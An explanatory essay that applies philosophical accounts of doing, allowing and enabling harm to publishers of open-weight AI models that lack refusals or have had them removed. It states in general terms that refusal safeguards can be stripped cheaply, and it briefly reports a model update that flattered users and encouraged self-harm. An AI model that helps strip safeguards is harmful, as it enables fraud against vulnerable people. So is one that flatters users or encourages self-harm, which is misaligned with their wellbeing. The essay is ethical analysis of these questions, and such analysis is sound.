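# Moral responsibility for releasing AI models with safeguards removed or never added

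## What is released, who is involved and what a safeguard does

People who publish artificial intelligence (AI) models decide whether a model will refuse to help with harmful requests. The best-known chatbots refuse some of these requests. For example, they will usually decline to help someone swindle a pensioner. Other models are released without this safeguard, because nobody added it or because somebody removed it. A person who uses such a model to do harm is plainly at fault. The publisher is harder to judge, because they did not do the harm themselves, may never have heard of the person who did, and may have had good reasons for publishing. Moral philosophers have written extensively about cases in which one person's conduct makes another's wrongdoing possible, and their verdicts tend to depend on who did what, in which order, and what each person could still have prevented.

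### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A large language model, the kind of AI that runs a chatbot, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, a program converts the words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The finished weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

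An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, run it and change it. With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's computers and users send their requests there. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, counts Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM among the main open-weight families, and separates them from open-source models, whose makers also publish the training data and code. This difference matters less for questions of misuse because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

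The company behind a closed model runs it on computers the company controls, so it can log each request, check who is asking, close the account of a user it suspects of fraud, and change the model quickly. A downloaded model runs on a machine the user chooses, which can be offline, and the developer learns nothing about what the user does with it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people then downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that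 hosts models. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch to it or deleted the copies people had already downloaded. However, Bengio and colleagues regard removing a model from a hosting site as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined misuser can look for a copy that somebody has kept or uploaded elsewhere.

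A company that ignores reports of fraud on its closed model is at fault for each day it does nothing. Critics cannot fairly blame an open-weight developer for failing to monitor uses it has no way of monitoring, so their complaint has to be about its decision to release the weights and what it knew at the time.

### What safeguards do

A safeguard is anything built into or around a model to prevent harmful use. Bengio and colleagues describe seventeen techniques, some still experimental. Four matter most when a user asks for something harmful, and some of these remain much more effective than others once the weights are public.

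| Safeguard | How it works | What happens after a download |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered training data | The developer leaves harmful material out of the training text, so the model never learns from it | The gap in the model's knowledge travels with the file |
| Trained refusals | People rate the model's answers, and further training on the ratings teaches it to decline certain requests | The refusals travel with the file, as part of the weights |
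| External filters | A separate program screens requests and answers and blocks some of them | The filter works only if the new holder chooses to run it |
| Monitoring | The company looks for signs of misuse and cuts off the users responsible | Monitoring stops |

Even the safeguards included in the file are weak protection, because anyone who holds the weights can change a model's behaviour "with minimal cost and effort", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards already exist.

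The table omits a model's starting point. After its first round of training, a model has no tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency in later training, so a model may lack safeguards because its developer skipped this step rather than because someone removed them.

Which safeguard matters most also depends on the kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the training data seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, so it may keep much of virology out of a model. But a swindler needs fluent, friendly letters, and no developer could filter out the ability to write them without ruining the model for everyone else. The main safeguard against fraud is therefore the model's refusal to help, supported by monitoring where there is any.

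### The people between a model and a harm

At least six kinds of people can be involved between a model's training and its misuse. The original developer trains the model and publishes the weights. A modifier changes another developer's model and releases the result, often for harmless ends, as when the makers of Meditron adapted Llama for medicine. A redistributor passes on copies without changing how they behave. A host, such as Hugging Face or GitHub, stores models and offers them for download. An application builder puts a model inside a product, such as a customer-service assistant. The user types the requests. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) also includes the suppliers of computing power and data, and the social networks and app stores that spread a model's output.

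In practice, steps in the chain run in parallel, repeat or drop out, and one firm can hold several roles. For example, a host that lets visitors run models on its own machines can monitor that use much as an application builder can, so what it can do matters more than its label.

Several people may also have been able to stop the same harm. Srikumar and colleagues give the example of fake sexual images of real people. The developer can screen the training data, and a modifier can add content filters. The host can ban models made to produce such images, the application builder can detect them and take reports from users, and a social network can limit their spread. Each can then blame the others, and Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" in such a complicated chain. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through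 many hands in more than one jurisdiction, which makes accountability even harder to settle.

An application builder can also put safeguards around a model that has none. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, who says that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. A developer who left out refusals might therefore say that builders were supposed to supply their own. That is a fair reply about a model meant for use inside products, but a poor one when the user runs the downloaded file directly, because no builder is involved.

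### Four things that "responsible" can mean

In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, Vincent distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and uses the relations among them to explain how disputes about responsibility arise. Judging a release calls for a different, shorter list: causal responsibility, wrongness, blameworthiness and legal liability. People easily confuse these when they call someone responsible. A traffic accident can show how they differ.

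A man borrows his sister's car to take his feverish son to a clinic. He panics, drives through a red light and hits a parked van. Three people helped cause the collision: the father by driving, his sister by lending the car and the van's owner by parking it there. Only the father acted wrongly, since the fever was mild and he had time to stop. He deserves little blame, because most parents know that kind of panic. In some countries the law will make the sister pay for the damage to the van because she owns the car, although she did nothing wrong.

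A person can also cause harm and hardly be to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody could have expected. An act can also be wrong without causing any harm. The father would still have been wrong to run the light if he had hit nothing, and similarly, releasing a model can be wrong even if, by luck, no one ever misuses it.

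The difference between wrongness and blame is easier to overlook. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, describes two ways people answer for what they did. A person who offers a justification maintains that it was the right thing to do, all things considered. A person who offers an excuse admits that it was not, and explains the state that made him do it. The father might have had a justification if the boy had been dying, but the boy had only a mild fever, so the father has only an excuse.

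The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but it does not settle who must comply after somebody modifies one, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines under which a modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for such a change at more than one-third of the computing power used in the original training. A modifier who removes refusals will ordinarily use far less than that and so have none of a provider's duties under the Act. This is a legal test, and the amount of computing power has no obvious bearing on whether the modifier acted wrongly.

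### Four releases and one fraud

Suppose a man downloads a model to cheat retired people. He has it write letters in the name of their bank and answer their worried replies, and one woman loses her savings. A model with working safeguards would have refused him. Bengio and colleagues call the misuse of AI for scams and fraud well documented, though they note that systematic data on its extent are scarce. We can keep the man, the letters and the loss the same and vary only how the model came to lack working safeguards.

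- In the never-added case, a developer publishes a capable model without ever adding safeguards.
- In the own-removal case, a developer publishes a version from which it has taken out its own safeguards.
- In the third-party-removal case, someone else strips the safeguards from a developer's model and republishes it.
- In the removable-safeguard case, a developer publishes a model with safeguards, knowing that others will strip them.

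The woman suffers the same loss in every case, so if the publishers deserve different verdicts, it must be because of what each of them did, knew or owed. The third-party-removal case and the removable-safeguard case may even describe the same events, with the modifier judged in one and the original developer in the other. It would be a mistake to decide any of the cases by definition. Srikumar and colleagues, for instance, list the removal of guardrails as an example of intentional misuse, which condemns the modifier without considering why they removed the guardrails.

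These four cases are simplified. Real releases like them would probably lead to different numbers of frauds, and actual models often fall between the cases. For example, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a rival's model had been released "without meaningful safeguards", they meant that its safeguards were weak, not that it had none.

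### The order of the questions

Someone judging a release can avoid much confusion by taking the questions in order, because each answer affects what the later questions mean.

1. Did the publisher do harm, enable it or allow it? A person does harm when an unbroken sequence runs from that person's own conduct to the harm, enables it by removing an obstacle or supplying someone else with the means, and allows it by failing to prevent what he could have prevented. This comes first because it sets how good the publisher's reasons must be. On the view of the philosopher Warren Quinn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes, justifying harm that one does takes much stronger considerations than justifying harm that one merely allows.

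2. Did the publisher have a duty to provide a safeguard? The question is most pressing if the publisher only allowed the harm. Everyone fails to prevent countless harms, and the failure is wrong only where there was a duty to prevent them.

3. What did the publisher intend, foresee or overlook? Negligence is a failure to notice or guard against a risk that one should have noticed or guarded against, so nobody can establish it without knowing what the publisher's duties were.

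4. How much difference does the user's own free choice make? That plausibly depends on the publisher's state of mind. A publisher who hoped to attract swindlers can hardly shelter behind their choices in the way that one who never suspected them might.

5. Would the fraud have happened anyway? What matters here is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. To estimate it, a judge needs to know what the release gave the user and how set he was on the fraud, since a determined man may simply find another tool.

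6. Did the reasons for publishing justify the risk? The judge now has something to weigh: the size of the added risk, any duty that the publisher neglected, and how strong the reasons must be given whether the publisher did, enabled or allowed the harm. The answer can also reopen the matter of the publisher's state of mind. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so a charge of recklessness stays provisional until this point.

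7. Who deserves blame, and how much? If publishing the model was justified, the publisher has no blame to share with the user. If it was not, the publisher may still have what Gardner calls an excuse, and an excuse makes sense only once the judge has found that there was something to excuse.

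## Deciding whether a release does, enables or allows harm

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard uses two cases to introduce the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In the first, a rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a boulder rolling towards a third man, who is trapped on the slope. If she stops to free him, the two men in her vehicle will die. It seems permissible for her to drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking her road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it down onto the trapped man. It seems wrong for her to push it, even though she would again save two people and one would die.

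A publisher whose model helped a swindler can argue that the swindler did the harm and that the publisher, like the rescuer who drove on, only allowed it by leaving out safeguards. Whether this is true depends on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which philosophers have drawn in several ways.

Some philosophers deny that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters. James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Warren Quinn's reply, which separates how much justification an act needs from how bad the act is without it. The police need less reason than a neighbour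 to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a neighbour's. Similarly, allowing a death may need less justification than killing, even if an unjustified allowing is just as bad. So a publisher who merely allowed a fraud can justify the release with weaker reasons, but a publisher who had no good reason can't use this distinction as a defence.

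### Where the line runs

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, thought of a harm as the end of a sequence of events and distinguished four ways a person can be related to that sequence. A person initiates it by starting it, for example by pushing a boulder that was at rest. They sustain it by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They enable it by removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and they forbear to prevent it when they could stop it and do not. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it. She based the moral difference on rights. People have negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, and interfering with someone generally requires more justification than withholding help.

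Foot thought that a person can do harm without making any bodily movement. For example, an actor who stays at home on opening night spoils the play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs this example with one from Jonathan Bennett, in which a donor lets a child starve by phoning to cancel a regular payment. The donor acts but, at least on Foot's view, only allows harm.

Quinn objected that a person can allow harm when no harmful sequence is yet under way. A man usually lights his old neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes. The man has let the neighbour die, but it is odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger before the man left. Woollard replies that the order of events is unimportant. The rescuer who drives past the trapped man merely allows his death whether the boulder is already rolling or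 falls several hours later. The test is whether the sequence is independent of her conduct in the right way, though Woollard admits that Foot never explained what that way is. Developers usually publish a model before a particular swindler has thought of a particular fraud, but on Woollard's reading of Foot, they can still enable that fraud.

Under Quinn's own test, an agent does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if it is a failure to act. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other. The rescuer who drives on does act, but her driving explains the trapped man's death only because it explains why she did not free him. Her most direct contribution is therefore a failure to act. When she pushes the boulder, the push explains the death without having to explain some other contribution of hers,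 so she does harm.

Quinn also held that an object can act on a person's behalf. In his view, a passenger who could stop a train but lets it crush someone on the track, because he wants to reach his destination, kills that person. A company that lets its closed model keep writing a swindler's letters because it wants his subscription seems similar to this passenger. A developer whose model the swindler has downloaded does not, because it cannot stop the model.

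Bennett complained that Quinn never said what makes something an action. Without such an account, it is unclear why pushing a boulder is an action, since one could also describe it as failing to leave the boulder where it was. The same doubt arises about releases, since "published a model" and "did not add refusals" can both describe the same developer's conduct.

In later work, Woollard tries to complete Foot's account by asking what a harmful sequence consists of. She calls facts substantial if they are suited by their nature to be part of a sequence. The fact that a boulder rolled is substantial, but the fact that no rock stood in its way is normally just a condition that allowed the sequence to continue. A person does harm if an intact sequence of substantial facts runs from her conduct to something that belongs to the victim, such as his body. She allows harm if she is relevant only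 through a non-substantial fact about her own body or belongings. However, Woollard counts the absence of a barrier as part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim.

Her argument is based on ownership of our bodies. My body would hardly be mine if other people could damage it whenever they had something to gain, or demand its use whenever they had a need. To protect us against both, she argues, morality has to restrict doing harm and sometimes permit us to allow it.

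### Rolling carts and a third category

Removing a barrier seems to fall between doing and allowing. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think it belongs to neither, and defend this view with four short cases in their book *Responding to Global Poverty*. Woollard (2019) quotes all four in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*. In each case, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Bill, who is sitting at the bottom.

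- In Push, the cart stands at the top of the hill and Sue pushes it.
- In Stay Back, the cart is already rolling. Sue could put a rock in its way and does not.
- In Remove, the cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. Sue takes the rock away.
- In Dislodge, the cart stands at the top with a rock holding its wheel. Sue takes the rock away.

Barry and Øverland sort the cases by two criteria. The first, a relevant action, is met if the answer to "How was Sue relevant to Bill's injury?" mentions something she did. The second, a complete causal process, is met if an unbroken sequence links that action to the injury. Sue does harm in Push, which meets both criteria, and allows harm in Stay Back, which meets neither. In Remove she did something, but no process runs from her through the cart to Bill, because the cart was already moving. They say that she enables harm in this case, and they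 treat enabling as a separate category.

In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Barry and Øverland count Dislodge as doing harm, even though it involves the same arm movement as Remove. Sue does not push the cart, but she releases energy that the rock was holding back. They compare this to opening a dam above a town.

Remove is a closer match than Dislodge for stripping a model of its refusals. The case resembles Dislodge in that the capability was there all along and the refusals held it in, but even without refusals, a model on a disk does nothing until somebody types a request. If anything corresponds to the object rolling down the hill, it is the swindler carrying out his plan, and he acts by choice. Remove still leaves something out, because a publisher also gives the swindler the tool he uses. Barry and Øverland discuss that situation too, and say that a country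 that sells weapons to a regime enables the regime's killings but does not do them.

A variant of the example, meant to show that enabling is morally distinct, changes what the agent stands to lose. Two carts are rolling, one towards Sue and one towards you. The cart rolling towards you will crush one of your limbs unless you put a rock in front of it.

Suppose a cart is heading for Sue, and you could use a rock lying to one side to save either her life or your limb. It seems that you may save your limb. But if the rock is already in place to stop the cart, Barry and Øverland think you plainly may not take it, even to save your limb. They think it would be worse still to save your limb by putting the rock down on an innocent person's head. So a person must give up more to avoid enabling a death than to avoid allowing one, and perhaps more again to avoid killing.

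They explain this through the idea of giving rise to cost, which a person does when somebody suffers harm as a result of that person's presence, movements or choices. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) puts the idea as a complaint the victim could make, that he would be fine if the other person were not around. Bill can make this complaint to Sue in Push and in Remove, but not in Stay Back, where the cart would have hit him if Sue had never been born. As Woollard reports the argument, doers owe more than enablers because they have more control over whether they give rise to cost. That is plausible in the simple cases, because pushing a cart at someone is always dangerous, while moving a rock harms no one unless a cart is coming.

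Enabling harm also seems easier to justify than doing harm when it saves more people. Suppose a car with one person in it is heading for a cliff, and an obstacle will stop it. Barry and Øverland think you may take the obstacle to stop another car with two people in it, although you may not kill one person to save two. They grant that some people will disagree, because the one person was in no danger until you intervened.

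This should not reassure developers much, because Barry and Øverland treat some enabling very strictly. They think I may not give a loaded gun to someone I have good reason to think will murder with it, even to save my own life, but I may let that person get a gun from somebody else if I would die stopping them. They are nearly as strict about buying oil or minerals from a regime that will spend the money on terrorising its people, although the buyer supplies only the money for the weapons.

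The comparison with an AI model is imperfect because the person with the gun has a particular suspect in front of him, whereas a developer offers its model to everyone, including many people who will do no harm with it. The strictness of its duty must depend partly on what the developer could foresee.

### What people say about the carts

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Øverland and Matthew Lindauer tested whether other people see a third category. They ran three studies of 240 Americans each, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. Each participant read one story about two men, John and Tom. The stories were based on Push, Stay Back, Remove and a fourth case, Interpose, in which John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the cart's way.

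Each story had two versions. In one, John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily avoid it. In the other, he does not know and could not be expected to. Each of the eight versions had 30 readers in every study.

Readers in the first study had to classify the story as either "doing harm" or "allowing harm". Those in the second could also choose "enabling harm". Readers in the third rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. Each cell below gives the result for the version in which John knew, then for the version in which he did not.

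| Case | Called it "doing" (two options) | Called it "enabling" (three options) | John should compensate Tom (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 83%, 57% | 13%, 53% | 6.17, 4.87 |
| Stay Back | 10%, 7% | 20%, 17% | 4.27, 2.63 |
| Interpose | 60%, 40% | 53%, 77% | 6.00, 2.60 |
| Remove | 63%, 20% | 37%, 63% | 5.87, 2.50 |

When readers had only two words to choose from, their answers for Interpose and Remove fell between those for Push and Stay Back. When they had three, "enabling" was the most common answer for both Interpose and Remove. However, in the case where John knowingly removes the rock, only 11 readers chose "enabling", while 10 chose "doing" and 9 chose "allowing".

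The compensation ratings are the most useful result for judging a release. Participants thought John owed Tom about as much when he knowingly removed the rock as when he knowingly pushed the cart. If he removed the rock without knowing the danger, they thought he owed about as little as an innocent bystander. If people think about software the way they think about carts, they will treat a publisher who knew of the danger and could easily have avoided it much like a person who did the harm.

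The labels are less reliable. More than half the readers said that a man who pushes a cart into someone without knowing that anyone is there "enables" the injury. In their later book, Barry and Øverland claimed that judgments about Push stay the same whatever Sue knows, but these earlier figures do not support that well. The readers' opinion of John seems to have affected how they described what he did. Barry and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were similarly more likely to call bad behaviour "doing" harm.

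A critic who already thinks a publisher reckless will find it natural to say that the publisher did the harm, and may then use that description as evidence of how bad the release was. This is a problem for anyone who wants to settle what a publisher did before asking what the publisher knew.

The study's design limits its conclusions in two ways. Barry and colleagues varied John's knowledge and the ease of avoiding the harm together, so we can't tell which of the two affected the answers. The stories also have no equivalent of a swindler, who can decide not to cause harm, because Tom is injured by a cart.

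### Is enabling closer to doing or to allowing?

Samuel Rickless thinks enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it, so there is no need for a moral middle ground between doing and allowing harm. His best examples are set in hospitals. In one, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive, all of whom will die without it. If she unplugs the first patient to save the five, she seems to let him die rather than kill him.

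Other examples point the opposite way. A man jumps from a burning building towards a net, and his enemy pulls the net away. The enemy seems to kill him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. If a passer-by moves the net to catch five other people, he seems only to let the first man die.

Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow put forward a harder case. An innocent man stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever that opens the trapdoor. The lever only removes the floor that was holding the man up, yet pulling it is clearly killing him. Rickless agrees, and says that nothing threatened the man until then, so whoever pulls the lever starts a new harmful sequence rather than merely unblocking an old one.

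His answer saves the theory but narrows the protection it could give a publisher. If enabling is no worse than allowing only when the threat already existed independently, a developer who relies on Rickless has to show that the fraud was coming anyway in some form and that the model only removed an obstacle to it. A developer whose model gave an honest man both the idea of fraud and the means to commit it is closer to the person at the lever.

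Vihvelin and Tomkow distinguish doing harm from allowing it by whether the agent acted, so they would say that Sue does harm in Remove. Jeff McMahan thinks that removing a barrier sometimes counts as doing harm and sometimes as allowing it, depending largely on who supplied the barrier.

Woollard also thinks that removing a barrier sometimes does harm and sometimes allows it, and she tests Barry and Øverland's theory with two cases that differ only in who owns the barrier. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car would stop it. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard says that Bob did harm if the car was Victor's. If the car was Bob's, he enabled Victor's death, which she counts as a way of allowing it. If a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once, she thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's.

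Barry replies that Bob enables the death in both cases, but that one way of enabling can be much worse than another. Taking Victor's car violates Victor's property rights, and Bob would give up less by leaving it in place than by leaving his own. Both facts count against Bob, but what he did is still enabling. Similarly, a bystander who fails to save a child when he could have done so without any sacrifice has no excuse, but that doesn't make him a killer.

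Barry and Woollard agree that taking Victor's car is far worse. They disagree about whether ownership should affect how the act is classified, as Woollard holds, or be considered only afterwards, as Barry holds. Barry's procedure is better for judging releases because it lets us say what a publisher did before settling who had a right to the safeguard. If rights help decide what counts as doing harm, then classifying a release takes part of the moral argument for granted.

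Woollard's other objections are harder for Barry and Øverland to answer. She asks what pushing a cart and releasing one have in common that makes both complete causal processes. She argues that energy cannot be the general answer, because a bank transfer, a registrar's words at a wedding and the passing of a law can all be links in an intact sequence. Barry and Øverland said they would not try to cover such cases. Uploading a model looks much more like making a bank transfer than pushing a cart, so anyone who applies their theory to a model release has to extend it.

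She also asks how we identify the fact that makes someone relevant to a harm. When Woollard is late to collect her children, her husband asks whether she was struggling with a broken-down car or playing with a puppy. Both answers mention something she did, although her fault is that she was not at the school. She also does not share the intuition about the limb, since it is not obvious to her that you must lose your own limb rather than take the rock that protects Sue.

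### The four releases

None of these philosophers was writing about AI models, but their tests apply to the four releases and the fraud. The table shows the most likely result in each case.

| Release, and who is on trial | Foot | Quinn | Woollard | Barry and Øverland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never-added case: the developer | Enabling, which is a way of allowing | Doing, by publishing | Doing, if the sequence survives the user's choice | Enabling, by supplying the means |
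| Own-removal case: the developer | Enabling | Doing, by publishing | Doing, on the same condition | Enabling, by removing a barrier and supplying the means |
| Third-party-removal case: the modifier | Enabling | Doing, by republishing | Doing, on the same condition | Enabling, by removing a barrier and supplying the means |
| Removable-safeguard case: the developer | Enabling, with the modifier's help | Doing, by publishing | Doing, if the sequence survives both the modifier's choice and the user's | Enabling, by supplying what a modifier turns into the means |

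Foot's column is the least certain because she described removing a barrier, not handing someone a tool. We can treat the lack of a tool as a barrier, which makes the publisher an enabler. But suppose the swindler was about to give up because he could not face writing hundreds of friendly letters. The model then keeps a fraud going that would otherwise have stopped. This fits Foot's definition of sustaining, which she counted as doing harm.

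Quinn's test gives the harshest results, and they are probably too harsh. It would seem to count the publisher of a street map as doing harm when burglars use the map. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a similar but much broader worry. Almost anything we do will cause some unforeseeable harm in the long run, so if doing harm is so hard to justify, we should apparently do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that doing harm is harder to justify only if the conduct, judged in advance, raised somebody's risk of harm. Her condition would probably clear the mapmaker, but whether it clears a developer depends on what the model adds to the dangers people already face.

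On Woollard's account, how we classify the release depends on which fact connects the developer to the fraud. The developer uploads a file, the man downloads it, the model writes the letters and the woman pays. These are all events, so they look like an unbroken sequence. If the only connection were the model's lack of refusals, the developer would merely have allowed the harm, because that lack would be an absence among its own belongings, as with Bob and his own car. The swindler's free choice might also break the sequence, and the examples of carts and boulders don't settle whether it does.

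The answers in each column hardly change from row to row. A philosopher who thinks the developer in the never-added case enabled the fraud will think the same of the modifier who removed someone else's refusals. If one of them behaved worse, it must be for some reason other than the difference between doing, enabling and allowing. No entry in the table is forbearing to prevent, which is what Sue does in Stay Back.

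### Publishing as an act

A developer that never added refusals may object that it removed no safeguards and attacked nobody. On this view, it only failed to do some useful extra work, as people often do.

The obvious reply is that the developer acted by publishing the model. The missing refusals are a feature of what it published. A carmaker that sells a car without brakes has left something out, but few people would say that it merely allowed a crash.

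Bennett's way of sorting actions from failures to act supports this reply. He counts my part in an outcome as negative if a fact about what I did not do is enough to explain it. If I jog past while you drown, one could explain your death by saying that I was jogging, but the less informative fact that I did not pull you out is enough. An explanation of the fraud, however, has to mention that the developer published the model. The fact that the developer did not add refusals is not enough, because a model without refusals on a private disk would have been no use to the swindler.

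Another test is whether the developer could have met the woman's complaint by doing nothing. It could have, by keeping the weights to itself. You can't fulfil a duty to rescue a drowning man that way. The woman is demanding only that the developer either add refusals or refrain from publishing, which limits how it may act but doesn't require it to work for her benefit.

A developer can't show that it merely omitted something by arguing that no one would have objected to a version with refusals, and that the two versions differ only in work it did not do. That argument would excuse far too much. It would imply that someone who knowingly drives to work with failed brakes has only omitted a repair, because driving there with good brakes would have been permissible.

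A better objection is that every product lacks countless features that would have prevented some harm. Chemistry textbooks are sold without background checks on their readers, and we do not blame the publishers for that. So calling the missing refusals a feature of an act does not show that the act was wrong. To show that, we need to know which features a publisher has a duty to include. Expectations probably matter too. Researchers who download a model that has had only its first round of training expect it to have no refusals, whereas someone who buys a children's toy with a chatbot inside expects many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard holds that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

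The argument refutes the claim that leaving out the refusals was a mere omission, but it doesn't prove that the developer did harm. The donor who cancels a payment and the doctor who unplugs the respirator both act, yet on Foot's and Rickless's views they only allow harm. The developer may still say that it enabled the fraud but did not do it, and I think that is the most accurate description of all four releases.

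Some parties connected to a release only fail to act. An engineer with no say over whether the company publishes the model might skip its refusal training. A rival firm might notice that the model is being used for fraud and keep quiet.

The developer itself can also fail to act later on, and its failure is harder to classify than the rival's. Philosophers discuss a poisoner who puts a lethal dose in a man's teapot in the morning and could still warn him before he drinks in the afternoon. If she says nothing, she does not poison him a second time, but she is more responsible than an ordinary bystander who stays silent. Nathan Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. He also thinks her duty has limits, and that she may not drive over an innocent person to reach him. A developer that learns of the frauds a month after publishing cannot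 call the weights back, and it may not have foreseen the frauds. It can still warn the banks, and because the model is its own, it has a stronger reason to do so than a rival that knows just as much.

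## Removing one's own safeguard and removing someone else's

Most people think it matters whose protection a person takes away. A householder whose porch lamp happens to light an icy stretch of pavement may switch it off when he goes to bed. A stranger who smashes the lamp does something worse, even if the same passer-by slips in the dark either way. A developer could similarly argue that it may remove refusals from its model because it put them there, whereas a modifier who strips them from another firm's model is like the stranger. The general theories of doing and allowing harm give this difference little support, because most of them treat the developer and the modifier alike. Jeff McMahan's account of withdrawing aid supports it much better.

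### Nets, respirators and a remote village

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, discusses removing something that protects another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of his best-known case. A man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net beneath him. The firefighter then sees that two more people have jumped from a window several yards away, so he moves the net to catch them, and the first man dies. McMahan thinks the firefighter lets the man die. He gives the same verdict if a second firefighter moves the net for the same reason, because the two are working as a team. But if the second firefighter moves it because he wants the man dead, McMahan thinks he is acting on his own and kills the man. An enemy who takes the net while the firefighter's back is turned also kills the man.

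McMahan treats respirators the same way. An enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a patient's respirator kills the patient, but a doctor who switches it off with official approval lets the patient die.

In another case, you have given your accountant full power over your money. Because of a misunderstanding, he is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save lives in a remote village. You phone and tell him not to. Villagers will die because of something you did, but it seems clear that you have not killed them.

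Under McMahan's rule, someone who withdraws protection merely allows the harm if he provided the protection himself and it either still needs something from him or has not yet started to work. Otherwise he does harm.

| Case | Who provided the protection? | Does it still need anything from the provider? | Has it started to work? | McMahan's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighter moves his net | The firefighter | No, it stands by itself | No | Allows harm |
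| Enemy takes the net | The firefighter | No | No | Does harm |
| Doctor switches off the respirator | The hospital, for which the doctor acts | Yes, the use of the machine | Yes | Allows harm |
| Enemy switches off the respirator | The hospital | Yes | Yes | Does harm |
| You stop your accountant | You | Yes, your money | No | Allows harm |

The rule reflects a difference between stopping help partway and undoing help that is complete. If you are pulling a man out of a river, you can let go, though you may need a very good reason. Once he is safe on the bank, you can't push him back in and say that you have only withdrawn your help.

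Rickless objected that malice may be distorting our judgment of the enemy. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard answers with two cases in which the motive is the same. A man moves a net away from someone who has jumped, because he needs it to save his wife from another burning building. Woollard thinks he allows the death and acts permissibly if the net is his, but does harm and acts wrongly if it belongs to the person who jumped. Her cases suggest that McMahan was right to ask whose protection it is, but they do not support his verdict on the malicious second firefighter, which depends on what that firefighter secretly wants.

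### Whose protection it is

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, argues that ownership underlies McMahan's tests. She changes the village case so that your money sits in an account whose interest goes to the villagers every month, and they have been buying food with it for over a year. She thinks you still merely allow harm if you take your money back, even though the help is already working and continues without any action from you. In the original case, you did not arrange the help, which was the accountant's mistake, so you count as the provider only because the money is yours.

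This is also why she thinks it matters whether the car Bob drives out of the boulder's path is his own or Victor's. If it is Victor's, Bob takes away protection that Victor already had, as he would if he took someone's parachute before a jump. A car that Bob has rented or borrowed also counts as his while he has the use of it.

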